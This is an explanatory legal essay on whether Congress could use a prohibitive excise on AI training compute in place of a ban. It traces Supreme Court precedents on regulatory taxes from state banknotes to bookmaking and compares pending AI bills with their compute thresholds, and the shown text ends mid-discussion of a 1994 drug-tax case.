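# A prohibitive federal tax on AI training compute as an alternative to a ban

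## Why would Congress tax AI training instead of banning it?

A prohibitive tax is set so high that few or none of the people who would owe it go ahead with the taxed activity. Congress has imposed such taxes on state banknotes, yellow margarine and machine guns. In principle, it could also tax the training of the largest AI models this way. A company that wanted to train a model above a certain size would owe so much tax on the computation that it would drop the plan or build a smaller model.

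The case for taxing such training instead of banning it is partly procedural and partly constitutional. The Senate can pass tax measures by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need sixty votes to end debate. The constitutional argument starts from the fact that Congress may not forbid something merely because it thinks it is dangerous.

### The powers on the list

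A state legislature can outlaw an activity because it judges the activity harmful, as long as it respects constitutional rights. Congress, however, can pass a statute only under a power the Constitution gives it, and most of those powers are listed in Article I, section 8.

The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States", and is the usual proposed basis for a ban on AI training. The Taxing Clause lets Congress "lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises". A tax on training would most naturally be an excise, which is a tax on an activity, a transaction or the use of a thing. The Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress pass laws that carry out its other powers, such as a law requiring tax returns, but it can't support a law by itself. Congress might also rely on its defense powers for part of an AI law.

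Under current doctrine, most lawyers would expect a ban on commercial training to pass under the Commerce Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a report by Congress's own research staff, counts the clause among the broadest bases for federal legislation and notes that environmental, labor and civil rights laws rest on it. The Supreme Court lets Congress regulate economic activity that in the aggregate has a substantial effect on interstate commerce, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) it applied that rule even to marijuana that a patient grew at home for her own use. The rule applies far more easily to a company that buys chips from abroad and sells access to its model in every state. The limit from *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 health insurance case, does not obviously help a developer, because a majority of the Justices there objected to Congress compelling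 people who were doing nothing to buy a product, and training a large model is an activity. A ban on noncommercial training is more open to doubt. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there is not economic activity, and a university or a group of volunteers that trained a model and never sold it could try the same argument. *NFIB* also shows why a tax might be useful to Congress. The lower courts had mostly fought over the Commerce Clause, and the government lost on it, but the insurance mandate survived because the government had also defended it as a tax.

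### Taxing what Congress cannot regulate

That reserve argument goes back to a dispute over federal licenses. During the Civil War, Congress began to require people in many trades, including lottery ticket sellers and liquor retailers, to pay for a federal license. Some states had outlawed those two trades. When federal prosecutors charged sellers in those states with operating without the license, the sellers argued that Congress has no power over trade inside a state. Since a license is a permission, they said, Congress was claiming to permit something that only the state could permit.

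The Supreme Court answered this argument in the *License Tax Cases* (1867). Chief Justice Salmon Chase agreed that Congress could not authorize a trade within a state, but he considered the statute's "license" to be in substance a receipt for a tax, and the power to tax extends beyond the things Congress may regulate. The Constitution bars taxes on exports, requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, and requires excises to be uniform across the country. Within those limits, Chase wrote, the power "reaches every subject, and may be exercised at discretion." The sellers therefore owed the federal tax, and their states could still prosecute them for selling.

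Applied to AI, the holding means that a tax on training would not need any link to interstate commerce, so the volunteers who never sell their model would owe it on the same terms as OpenAI. It also means that paying the tax would not authorize a training run, and a state law or a later federal law could still prohibit it.

This matters less to a drafter today than it would have in 1867, when the courts treated liquor sales within a state as outside Congress's power to regulate. Since the late 1930s, the Court has read the commerce power so broadly that it covers most of what a tax could cover, so for ordinary commercial training the taxing power would be a backup. The *License Tax Cases* establish that Congress may tax an activity it cannot regulate, but leave open how heavily. The Court has since upheld taxes clearly meant to discourage an activity, such as the levy on firearms dealers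 in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), though it has not upheld every such tax.

### What a training tax would count

A tax needs something to measure. For AI the natural candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. (FLOP is a count. The confusingly similar FLOPS is a speed, operations per second.)

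For a standard language model, engineers estimate the count with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design, about a month at 40 percent of their peak speed.

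Legislators already use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, though it may try to rebut the presumption. These rules have applied since August 2025. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

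Both laws require disclosure, risk assessment and incident reporting, but neither prohibits training. For the purposes of a tax, a frontier training run is one above a threshold of this kind, whether enacted or only proposed.

### The bills before Congress

The most far-reaching proposal pending at the end of 2026 is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on September 23 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar followed a day later with H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

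The bill's ban covers artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). Its pause covers "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until that department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Developers would then need a charter. They would also have to submit plans before development and win approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could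 go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, calls the "corporate death penalty".

Superintelligence has proved hard to define. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the press release covers only those that exceed it across most domains. Roll Call describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives a similar list as the definition of superintelligence itself. A compute tax could make very little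 use of the ban's definition, because nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it. But it could use the threshold from the pause, because a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance and count them as they run.

Other members have narrower plans. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*), though in mid-November Crowell & Moring still listed his Human Control Over AI Act as a bill he planned to introduce. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on an individual frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". His Democratic co-author is reportedly reworking the bill and may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).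 Sanders has also targeted hardware with S. 4214, which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safety legislation. The Senate referred that bill to its Commerce Committee in March (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The two pending bills with compute thresholds compare with the laws in force as follows.

| Measure | Training compute | What happens above the line | Status, end of 2026 |
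|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | more than 10^26 operations | Disclosure and incident reports | In force |
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission | In force |
| S. 2938 | more than 10^26 operations | No deployment in commerce without federal testing | Pending |
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | 10^25 operations or more | Pause on training, then charters and approval | Pending |

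S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, shows its constitutional basis most plainly. Under its text on Congress.wiki, no person may deploy an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" without complying with the federal program. Lawyers call such a phrase a jurisdictional hook because it ties each violation to the Commerce Clause. The hook suits a rule about deployment better than one about training, which happens before there is anything to sell.

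The sponsors' press release for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act names no constitutional power, and its description of the ban, which says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, does not mention commerce. That omission would not invalidate the act, because the Supreme Court held in *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948) that a statute's validity does not depend on which power Congress recites. A court would ask whether any power the Constitution gives Congress is enough to support the act, and the government would almost certainly argue commerce first, perhaps with defense as a second argument. The sponsors liken their prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contains findings about both commerce and the common defense. The taxing power could not support the act as it stands, because the act punishes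 violators instead of taxing them.

None of these bills is close to passage. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the ban long odds in a Republican Congress, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it is still in committee. Bills not enacted by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a friendlier Congress. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by the count of Lau and colleagues. But ending a filibuster takes sixty Senate votes, and overriding a veto from President Trump, who opposes such controls, would take two-thirds of both chambers. A tax could pass the Senate with a simple majority if it qualified for reconciliation, but Trump could still veto it.

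Few AI company leaders support a full stop either. On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an outline of frontier AI legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems building their successors. In it he called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A moderate tax might appeal to someone with that view, because Congress could set it to slow training without ending it, but a prohibitive tax would be meant to stop training, as a ban would.

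A tax would discourage training without making it illegal. S. 2938 sets a fine of at least $1,000,000 for each day of violation, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A developer that deployed its model in violation of the act and paid the fine would still be breaking the law, and a court could order it to stop, whereas a developer that owed a tax of the same amount and paid it would be acting legally. The tax lets developers choose between paying and holding off, while a ban is meant to remove that choice. Sanders said of his own bill that "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes." A tax rate low enough to leave developers a real choice will let the richest keep training, but a rate that leaves them none could lead a court to treat the tax as a punishment for training, and Congress would then need the Commerce Clause after all.

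## Has the Supreme Court upheld taxes meant to suppress an activity?

Between 1869 and 1953, the Supreme Court upheld federal taxes on state banknotes, colored margarine, firearms dealers, marijuana and bookmaking. In each case, people who wrote or backed the tax wanted less of the activity. An AI developer would probably lose a challenge to a training tax if its only argument was that Congress wanted to deter training.

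The cases give weaker support to a tax so high that nobody would pay it. The banknote tax came closest to eliminating its target, but the Court also relied on Congress's power over the currency to uphold it. Congress ended the manufacture of white phosphorus matches with little more than a tax, but the Supreme Court never ruled on that tax.

### State banknotes

Before the Civil War the United States had no national paper money. Banks with state charters printed their own notes, which promised the holder gold or silver coin and circulated as cash. During the war Congress issued its own notes and chartered national banks that issued more. At first it taxed the state banks' notes lightly, at one or two percent a year. Once the national currency was plentiful, Congress acted against the state notes by taxing any bank that paid them out ten percent of their face value. It passed this tax in 1865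 and broadened it in 1866.

Few banks could earn enough on a note to cover the tax. A bank that lent out $100 of its own notes at seven percent interest, for example, would collect $7 in a year and owe $10 in tax.

The Veazie Bank of Maine refused to pay. When the federal collector moved to seize its property, it paid under protest and sued him. Its lawyers argued that the rate was so excessive that Congress could only have wanted to destroy the bank's right under Maine law to issue notes. In *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), Chief Justice Chase, who had championed the national banks as Lincoln's Treasury Secretary, rejected this argument for two reasons. First, courts cannot limit how heavily Congress uses a power it has. If a tax is oppressive, he wrote, "the responsibility of the legislature is not to the courts, but to the people". Second, Congress had set up a national currency under its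 constitutional powers over money and could protect it by restraining rival notes.

The second answer would have been enough by itself. If Congress could have banned state banknotes, it could surely tax them out of existence, whatever the limits of the taxing power on its own. *Veazie Bank* therefore best supports a tax on something Congress could also ban. That probably includes commercial AI training, so a court could uphold a training tax on two grounds, as Chase did.

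Two Justices, Samuel Nelson and David Davis, dissented. They argued that a bank's notes are debts rather than property, and they thought Congress was really taxing the states' power to charter banks. They put the total federal burden on state banks at about sixteen percent a year and wrote that it had "proved fatal" to them. The tax did drive state bank notes out of circulation, and many state banks closed or took national charters. But others survived and later flourished by taking deposits that customers could draw on by check. Congress taxed those deposits at only half a percent a year.

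Ten years later, in *National Bank v. United States* (1879), the Court followed *Veazie Bank* and upheld a ten percent tax on notes issued by towns and cities. It treated the tax as falling on the notes' use as money rather than on the notes themselves. Congress could similarly describe a compute tax as a tax on using chips to train a model, not on owning them.

### Colored margarine

Makers could produce margarine for about half the price of butter, according to Oxford University Press' *McCray v. United States*, a teaching edition of the next case. Margarine was naturally white, and most people wanted it yellow, but dairy farmers wanted it to stay white. Congress had taxed all margarine at two cents a pound since 1886. In 1902 it raised the rate to ten cents for margarine artificially colored to look like butter and cut it to a quarter of a cent for the rest, so the tax on colored margarine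 was forty times the tax on plain.

Congress was fairly open about its aim. *NFIB v. Sebelius and the Transformation of the Taxing Power* (Cushman 2014), a law professor's history of these cases, quotes the House committee as wanting to take away "the large profit" in passing margarine off as butter. Senators who opposed the bill called it a plan to destroy the industry.

Leo McCray, an Ohio retailer, bought a fifty-pound package of yellow margarine with stamps showing that tax had been paid at a quarter cent a pound, or twelve and a half cents in total. At the rate for colored margarine, ten cents a pound, the tax was five dollars. When the government sued him for a $50 penalty, he argued that the ten-cent tax would make colored margarine impossible to sell and that Congress had no power to destroy a trade that only the states could regulate.

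The government denied that the tax was prohibitive. Its lawyers cited census figures in which margarine, with the tax added, cost about as much as butter. They also cited dealers' testimony that good butter in Chicago still sold for about two cents a pound more than colored margarine. Production had fallen, but the government attributed the drop to the end of fraudulent sales.

In *McCray v. United States* (1904), Justice Edward White assumed for the sake of argument that the tax would destroy the business, and the Court upheld it anyway. He reasoned that the act on its face levied an excise, which Congress has the power to do. A court that struck down the tax because it disliked Congress's motive would be abusing its own power to correct an abuse by Congress. Like Chase, White left the remedy to the voters.

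White admitted that the currency ground in *Veazie Bank* "may weaken the authoritative force" of what Chase had written there about motive, but he found the reasoning persuasive in itself and noted that later decisions had adopted it. The tax in *McCray* had to rest on the taxing power alone, because hardly anyone in 1904 thought that Congress could ban making margarine within a state. *McCray* is therefore a better precedent than *Veazie Bank* for a prohibitive training tax, although the Court only assumed that the margarine tax was destructive, and the government disputed that it was.

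White also conceded, for argument's sake, that judges should strike down a tax if Congress had plainly imposed it only to destroy rights that no free government could take away. Colored margarine was an easy case because the Court had already let states ban it as deceptive. By the government's count, twenty-nine states did, including Ohio, where McCray had his shop. A developer relying on this exception would have to show that training a large model is such a right, perhaps as a form of speech. That would be hard, but the government would have no precedent like the margarine rulings, because no court has yet held that a state may forbid such training.

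Three Justices dissented without giving reasons. White later had doubts about such taxes, and as Chief Justice in 1919 he dissented when the Court upheld a federal narcotics tax by five votes to four in *United States v. Doremus*.

The margarine industry adapted to the tax. White margarine was almost untaxed, and the 1902 act made an exception for people who colored it for their own family table. Manufacturers later sold households the dye along with the margarine. Manufacturers still paid the higher rate on some margarine. *William Moxley v. Henry Hertz*, a later Supreme Court case, began when a manufacturer sued for a refund after paying ten cents a pound on 284,998 pounds, or roughly $28,500.

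### White phosphorus matches

The tax on white phosphorus matches is the clearest example of a federal tax that ended what it taxed. Workers who breathed the fumes in match factories could develop "phossy jaw", in which the jawbone decays. Many legislators doubted that Congress could regulate factory conditions, so in 1912 it taxed the matches at two cents per hundred, which was more than they sold for. It also banned their import and export. The tax took effect in 1913 and manufacture stopped.

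No match company challenged the tax in the Supreme Court, and the companies had little reason to. They had a safer substitute, phosphorus sesquisulfide, and the largest of them, the Diamond Match Company, had already given up its patent on the chemical. A company that switched alone might have lost customers to cheaper rivals, but the tax made all of them switch together.

This is evidence that a prohibitive tax can work, but it isn't much evidence that the Court would allow one, since nobody asked it to decide. Congress also shouldn't expect AI developers to accept such a tax as readily. A developer could respond to a training tax by building a smaller model, but if it expects to make its money from the largest models, a smaller one would be a poor replacement, and the developer would have a strong reason to sue.

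### Machine guns and sawed-off shotguns

A government lawyer would probably cite the 1937 firearms case first. It arose under the National Firearms Act of 1934, which Congress passed to keep machine guns and similar weapons away from gangsters.

The officials who proposed the act were open about why they wanted a tax. At the House hearings, Attorney General Homer Cummings said the federal government had "no inherent police powers" to deal with local crime. His assistant Joseph Keenan repeatedly told the committee that Congress could not ban the ownership of machine guns. Representative Fred Vinson of Kentucky asked him whether this was why the Justice Department wanted to act "indirectly through the taxing power". Keenan replied that the Supreme Court had approved the approach in its narcotics cases. *The Power to Tax, The Second Amendment, and the Search* (Halbrook, 2025) is the source for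 these exchanges. Halbrook is a lawyer who campaigns for gun rights and wants Congress to cut back the act. The first version of the bill also covered pistols and revolvers, but Congress dropped them after the National Rifle Association objected.

As passed, the act covered machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, silencers and some other concealable weapons. Importers and manufacturers owed $500 a year, pawnbrokers $300 and other dealers $200. Each transfer of a covered weapon was also taxed $200. According to Halbrook, lawmakers chose that amount because a machine gun cost about that much, which made it a 100 percent tax. He puts $200 in 1934 at more than $4,700 in today's money, and the average family then earned about $1,500 a year.

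Relative to price, the tax was much heavier on a cheap gun than on a machine gun. In April 1936 Max Sonzinsky, who kept a small store in East St. Louis, Illinois, sold a sawed-off Winchester shotgun for $10. Its barrel was under sixteen inches long, and the act covered any shotgun with a barrel under eighteen inches. Sonzinsky had never registered as a dealer or paid the dealer tax. A jury convicted him of dealing without paying the tax and of possessing a gun that had reached him without the proper paperwork. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit upheld the first conviction and threw out the second for lack of evidence (*Sonzinsky v. United States*, 1936).

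Sonzinsky's lawyers told the Supreme Court that he owed $200 to be a dealer and another $200 to transfer a gun worth $10. They argued that no dealer could pay that much, so Congress must have been trying to prohibit the trade, which only the states had the power to do, rather than raise money. They added that the separate tax on manufacturers made the burden worse.

The sum of $400 slightly overstates the tax on a $10 gun, because the $200 dealer tax was annual. A dealer who sold forty such guns in a year would pay $5 of it per gun. The $200 transfer tax, twenty times the gun's price, applied to every sale.

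In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), the Court ruled only on the tax on gun dealers, not the tax on gun transfers. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone noted that only the conviction over the dealer tax remained, that the two taxes fell on different activities, and that the government could collect either without the other. The ruling is therefore narrower than people who cite it tend to admit. A compute tax that a developer owed on every training run would resemble the transfer tax, and the Court never decided whether a $200 tax on the transfer of a $10 gun was constitutional.

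The reasoning, though, applies well beyond the dealer tax. "Every tax is in some measure regulatory," Stone wrote, since any tax makes one activity more expensive than another. A tax is still a tax if it restricts or even suppresses the activity taxed. Judges may not look for Congress's hidden motives, or infer from how strongly a tax deters people that Congress was secretly using a power it lacks. Under that rule, neither Sonzinsky's arithmetic nor the candor of Cummings and Keenan mattered.

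Stone also noted that the dealer tax came with no rules of conduct except registration, which helps the government collect the money, and that the act did not describe or treat dealing in these guns as a crime. The tax was also, in his words, "productive of some revenue". According to a footnote, 27 dealers nationwide paid it in 1934 and 22 in 1935. At $200 each, the tax can't have raised more than $5,400 and $4,400 in those years.

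It is unclear how much Stone's conclusion depends on that footnote. He may have thought that a tax has to raise some revenue, or he may just have been noting a convenient fact. Either way, he could cite dealers who had paid, while the government would have no payments to cite if a training tax deterred everyone. Payment by 22 dealers is weak evidence that a measure is a tax, but there would have been even less evidence of this kind for the match tax.

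The decision was publicly unanimous. Cushman found the Justices' replies to Stone's draft among Stone's papers. Most agreed, but Justice James McReynolds wrote, "I don't think so; but if all others do they must prevail though wrong."

The tax became a weaker deterrent over time because Congress left it at $200 for nine decades while prices rose. Congress then cut the transfer tax to zero for most of these weapons from 2026. Halbrook notes that registered silencers and short-barreled rifles had become common well before the cut. A tax fixed in dollars deters buyers only while they consider the amount large. For AI companies, which have raised their spending very quickly, that might not be long.

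### Marijuana and bookmaking

The two later cases added less to the doctrine, but they show how far the Court was prepared to take it.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal tax on marijuana sales in *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), as Cushman recounts. The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 charged doctors, growers and dealers between $1 and $24 a year to register. Registered buyers paid a tax of $1 an ounce, and unregistered buyers paid $100, which was far more than the drug cost on the street. If a sale was made without the official order form and the buyer didn't pay the tax, the seller owed it. The Senate report said the act would raise revenue and make marijuana "extremely difficult" to get for illicit use. The sellers in *Sanchez*, whom the government had billed for the tax, argued that it was a penalty. Justice Tom Clark wrote that a tax remains valid even if it "definitely deters"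 the activity, and even if the revenue is negligible or only a secondary purpose.

The word "negligible" helps anyone who wants to defend a training tax, but negligible revenue is still more than none, and registered doctors and manufacturers could keep trading at $1 an ounce. Congress was taxing one set of buyers out of a market that stayed open to another, as it had done with yellow and white margarine. Illicit buyers mostly ignored the tax.

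Congress next turned to gambling with the Revenue Act of 1951, which taxed wagers, required bookmakers to register with the tax authorities, and charged them $50 a year. Supporters said openly that they were targeting professional gamblers, according to Oxford University Press' teaching edition of *United States v. Kahriger*. Representative Jere Cooper said he hoped the tax would eliminate illegal gambling, but it didn't. When *United States v. Kahriger* (1953) reached the Supreme Court, the tax was bringing in more than $4 million a year, well above the firearms and narcotics taxes. Justice Stanley Reed upheld it for a majority of six. He acknowledged that Congress had wanted to curb gambling but did not count that against the tax, because the same had been true of earlier taxes on margarine, narcotics, guns and marijuana. He considered whether the statute contained provisions "extraneous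 to any tax need", and he thought that registration simply made the tax easier to collect. The majority included Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who as a congressman in 1934 had asked Keenan about acting indirectly through the taxing power.

Justice Felix Frankfurter made the fullest case that such taxes are a pretext in his *Kahriger* dissent. He wrote that Congress was trying to control conduct that the Constitution left to the states, and that the Court should not ignore this "merely because Congress wrapped the legislation in the verbal cellophane of a revenue measure". He thought it was true that a tax is still a tax even if it discourages the activity it taxes, but that this stock phrase could not decide a real case. He was also troubled that registration made bookmakers confess to crimes under state law. The Court accepted that last objection in 1968, when it overruled *Kahriger* on self-incrimination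 but left the taxing-power ruling in place.

Frankfurter was right about Congress's purpose, but his pretext argument depends on the conduct lying outside Congress's other powers. In 1953 both sides assumed this about a local bookmaker. Commercial AI training probably falls within the commerce power, so the argument would be strongest against a tax on people who train models but never sell them.

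### How far the precedents reach

The taxes differ on three points that a court would want to know about.

| Tax | What became of the activity | Did the Court rely on another power? | Was the activity otherwise lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State banknotes | Notes disappeared; banks turned to deposits | Yes, over currency | Yes, under state charters |
| Colored margarine | Shrank; white margarine replaced it | No | Not in 29 states |
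| Phosphorus matches | Ended | No ruling | Yes |
| Firearms dealers | 22 paid in 1935 | No | Not a crime under the taxing act |
| Marijuana | Registered trade allowed; illicit trade went on | No | Only for medical and industrial use in most states |
| Bookmaking | Went on | No | Not in most states |

A decision upholding a prohibitive training tax would combine three features that no case in the table has together: a lawful activity, near-total suppression, and a ruling that rests on the taxing power alone. *McCray* comes closest, if one accepts Justice White's assumption that the tax would destroy the business it taxed. *Sonzinsky* is next, though the government could point to a few dealers who had paid the tax.

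The fact that AI training is legal both weakens and strengthens the case for upholding a compute tax. Where states had already outlawed an activity, as most had outlawed bookmaking, a federal tax took away little that the law still protected, and White relied on this point in the margarine case. But a charge on an illegal activity looks more like a punishment than a charge on a legal one, and Stone noted in the dealer tax's favor that the act did not treat the business as criminal. The second point seems to matter more for a compute tax, so Congress would do well to keep training legal for anyone who pays and to say so in the statute.

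The Court did not decide any of these cases on the tax rate itself. It upheld a margarine tax at forty times the ordinary rate and a marijuana tax at a hundred times the rate for registered buyers. The Justices paid more attention to what else Congress had put in the statute. In 1922, they struck down a tax on companies that employed children because Congress had attached a set of labor rules to it.

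## When has the Court called a tax a penalty?

The Supreme Court has called a federal tax a penalty in two main situations. In some cases, Congress used the tax to make companies follow rules that it had written for their industry but lacked the power to impose. In others, the charge fell only on people who had broken the law. A tax on every large training run, at a set rate per operation, fits neither description. But a tax that excused developers who followed federal safety rules would resemble the first group of cases, and a tax on training that Congress had also banned would look like a punishment.

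### The child labor tax

In 1916 Congress banned the interstate shipment of goods from companies that employed children under 16 in mines or under 14 in factories. The ban also applied if factory workers aged 14 or 15 worked more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week, or at night. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918). The majority thought that only the states could regulate factory work, and that Congress was using its power over commerce to do so.

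Congress then tried a tax, relying on *McCray*, the 1904 decision on colored margarine. It kept the same labor standards and charged any company that broke them ten percent of its net profits for the year. The Drexel Furniture Company of North Carolina got a bill for $6,312.79 because a boy under 14 had worked in its factory during 1919. It paid under protest and sued for a refund.

The company won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for eight of the nine Justices, pointed to four features of the law:

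- It set out a detailed code of conduct, covering ages, workplaces, hours and days.
- A company owed a tenth of its profits whether it had employed 500 children for a year or one child for a day.
- A company owed nothing if it did not know that the child was too young. Taft wrote that such a requirement of knowledge belongs with penalties, not taxes.
- Labor Department officials could inspect the factory, as well as the tax officials who would normally do so.

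Given these features, Taft wrote, "a court must be blind not to see" that Congress meant to stop child labor.

The tax rate seems to have mattered less. Ten percent of profits was a lot to pay for employing one boy, but a company with many child workers might have saved more than that in wages. If a factory made $60,000 a year, $10,000 of it from hiring children instead of adults, it would have owed $6,000 in tax and still gained $4,000. The margarine tax was probably more destructive, and the Court had upheld it. Taft accepted that earlier decisions might have stopped him from treating the tax as a prohibition if Congress had simply taxed a commodity heavily.

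Taft was more worried that Congress could write a complete set of rules for any subject the Constitution left to the states, and then "tax" everyone who departed from them. This objection depends on Congress having no power to make the rules directly. Where one government can impose both a tax and a penalty, he wrote, the difference between them "may be immaterial".

If commercial AI training falls within the commerce power, a court could call a compute tax a penalty and still uphold it. The distinction between a tax and a penalty would decide the case only for training outside that power.

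### Grain and coal

On the same day in 1922, the Court unanimously struck down a tax on grain futures, which are contracts to deliver grain at a later date. The Future Trading Act of 1921 taxed them at 20 cents a bushel, but exempted sales on exchanges that the Secretary of Agriculture had approved. To win approval, an exchange had to accept federal conditions, including admitting farmers' cooperatives as members. The directors of the Chicago Board of Trade planned to comply, so eight of its members sued both the directors and the government.

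Wheat was selling for $1.05 a bushel when the members brought *Hill v. Wallace* (1922), so the tax of 20 cents a bushel came to about 19 percent of the price. An existing federal tax on the same contracts was two cents per $100. On a contract for 100 bushels, a trader would have owed about two cents under the old tax and another $20 under the new one, unless the exchange had approval. Taft held that the child labor decision covered the case, because the tax was meant to make exchanges obey the Secretary, and many of the Secretary's conditions had nothing to do with collecting the tax.

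In *Hill*, the Court extended its child labor ruling to a tax with an exemption. The child labor law taxed companies for breaking its rules. The grain law instead taxed traders by default and exempted them if their exchange followed the rules, but the Court treated this tax as a penalty too.

The same act also taxed grain options, which give the holder a right, but not an obligation, to buy or sell later. The Court struck down this 20-cent tax in *Trusler v. Crooks* (1926). It compared the tax with the usual price of an option, noted that the tax ruled out such trading in practice, and concluded that Congress wanted to prohibit the contracts rather than raise revenue. An AI developer could use that reasoning against a prohibitive training tax. But the Justices regarded the options tax as part of a regulatory plan that they had already mostly struck down, so *Trusler* is weaker authority against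 a high tax that stands alone.

Congress was able to regulate grain futures without the tax. Four months after *Hill*, it passed a new law under the Commerce Clause, and the Court upheld that law in *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Olsen* (1923).

In 1935 Congress tried a similar method on coal, as Cushman recounts in his history of these cases. It taxed soft coal at 15 percent of its sale price and gave a 90 percent credit to producers who accepted a federal code on prices, wages and hours. On coal worth $2 a ton, a producer who refused the code would owe 30 cents, and one who accepted it would owe three cents. The Court held in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) that the tax was a penalty for refusing the code, although a House committee had expected it to raise $10 million a year even if every producer accepted.

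*Carter Coal* is weaker evidence about the taxing power than it looks, since the government had conceded that the charge rested on the commerce power. The government lost because the Court thought the commerce power did not cover mine labor, a view it soon abandoned. A training tax with a large credit for developers who passed federal safety tests would look much like the coal tax. But if the taxing power did not support it, the government could still defend the tax on commercial developers with the commerce argument that failed in 1936.

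### Charges on people who break the law

Justice George Sutherland gave a simpler definition of a penalty in *United States v. La Franca* (1931), a case about liquor taxes. He wrote that a tax is a compulsory contribution to the cost of government, while a penalty is a charge imposed "as punishment for an unlawful act." This is narrower than Taft's approach, since Taft called the child labor tax a penalty while acknowledging that it did not make employing children illegal.

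Sutherland's definition fits *United States v. Constantine* (1935) well. Constantine sold malt liquor at his restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, where state and city law prohibited it. He had paid the $25 federal tax on retail liquor dealers. But Congress charged another $1,000 a year to anyone who sold liquor in violation of state or local law, and a federal trial court convicted him of not paying it.

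Justice Owen Roberts wrote for the majority that Constantine owed the $25. A business that breaks the law still has to pay its ordinary taxes, since it would be strange to let the owner use his crime as an excuse. But the $1,000 was a penalty, because he owed it only for committing a crime and it was forty times the normal tax. Congress had no power to punish violations of Alabama law, so the charge was invalid.

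The margarine tax in *McCray* was the same multiple of the ordinary rate, and McCray had also sold a product his state banned. But sellers owed the higher margarine rate even in states that allowed colored margarine, while only lawbreakers owed the $1,000. So the size of the charge can't explain why the two cases came out differently.

During Prohibition, the government could have collected the $1,000 whether it was called a tax or a penalty, because the Eighteenth Amendment let Congress punish liquor sales. In 1926 the Treasury listed the charge as a penalty. After repeal, the Treasury began calling it a tax, but the Court looked at how the charge worked and rejected the new label.

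Justice Benjamin Cardozo dissented, joined by Justices Louis Brandeis and Harlan Fiske Stone. He argued that Congress might reasonably have thought that illegal dealers made more money than honest ones, or that collecting tax from them cost more. In his view the majority had guessed at a hidden purpose, and "the process of psychoanalysis has spread to unaccustomed fields." His objection is somewhat persuasive, but it is hard to apply to a charge imposed only on people who broke the law.

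The Court returned to the problem in *Montana Dept. of Revenue v. Kurth Ranch* (1994), a case about a state tax on illegal drugs. Montana charged at least $100 an ounce for marijuana. Taxpayers didn't have to file a return until after they were arrested, and the state collected the tax only after they had paid any fines. In October 1987, about two weeks after the tax took effect, police raided a farm where six members of the Kurth family grew marijuana. All six pleaded guilty, and two went to prison. The state then sought tax on the drugs. The Supreme Court considered only the $181,000 tax on 1,811 ounces of marijuana, which was about four times what the marijuana was worth.

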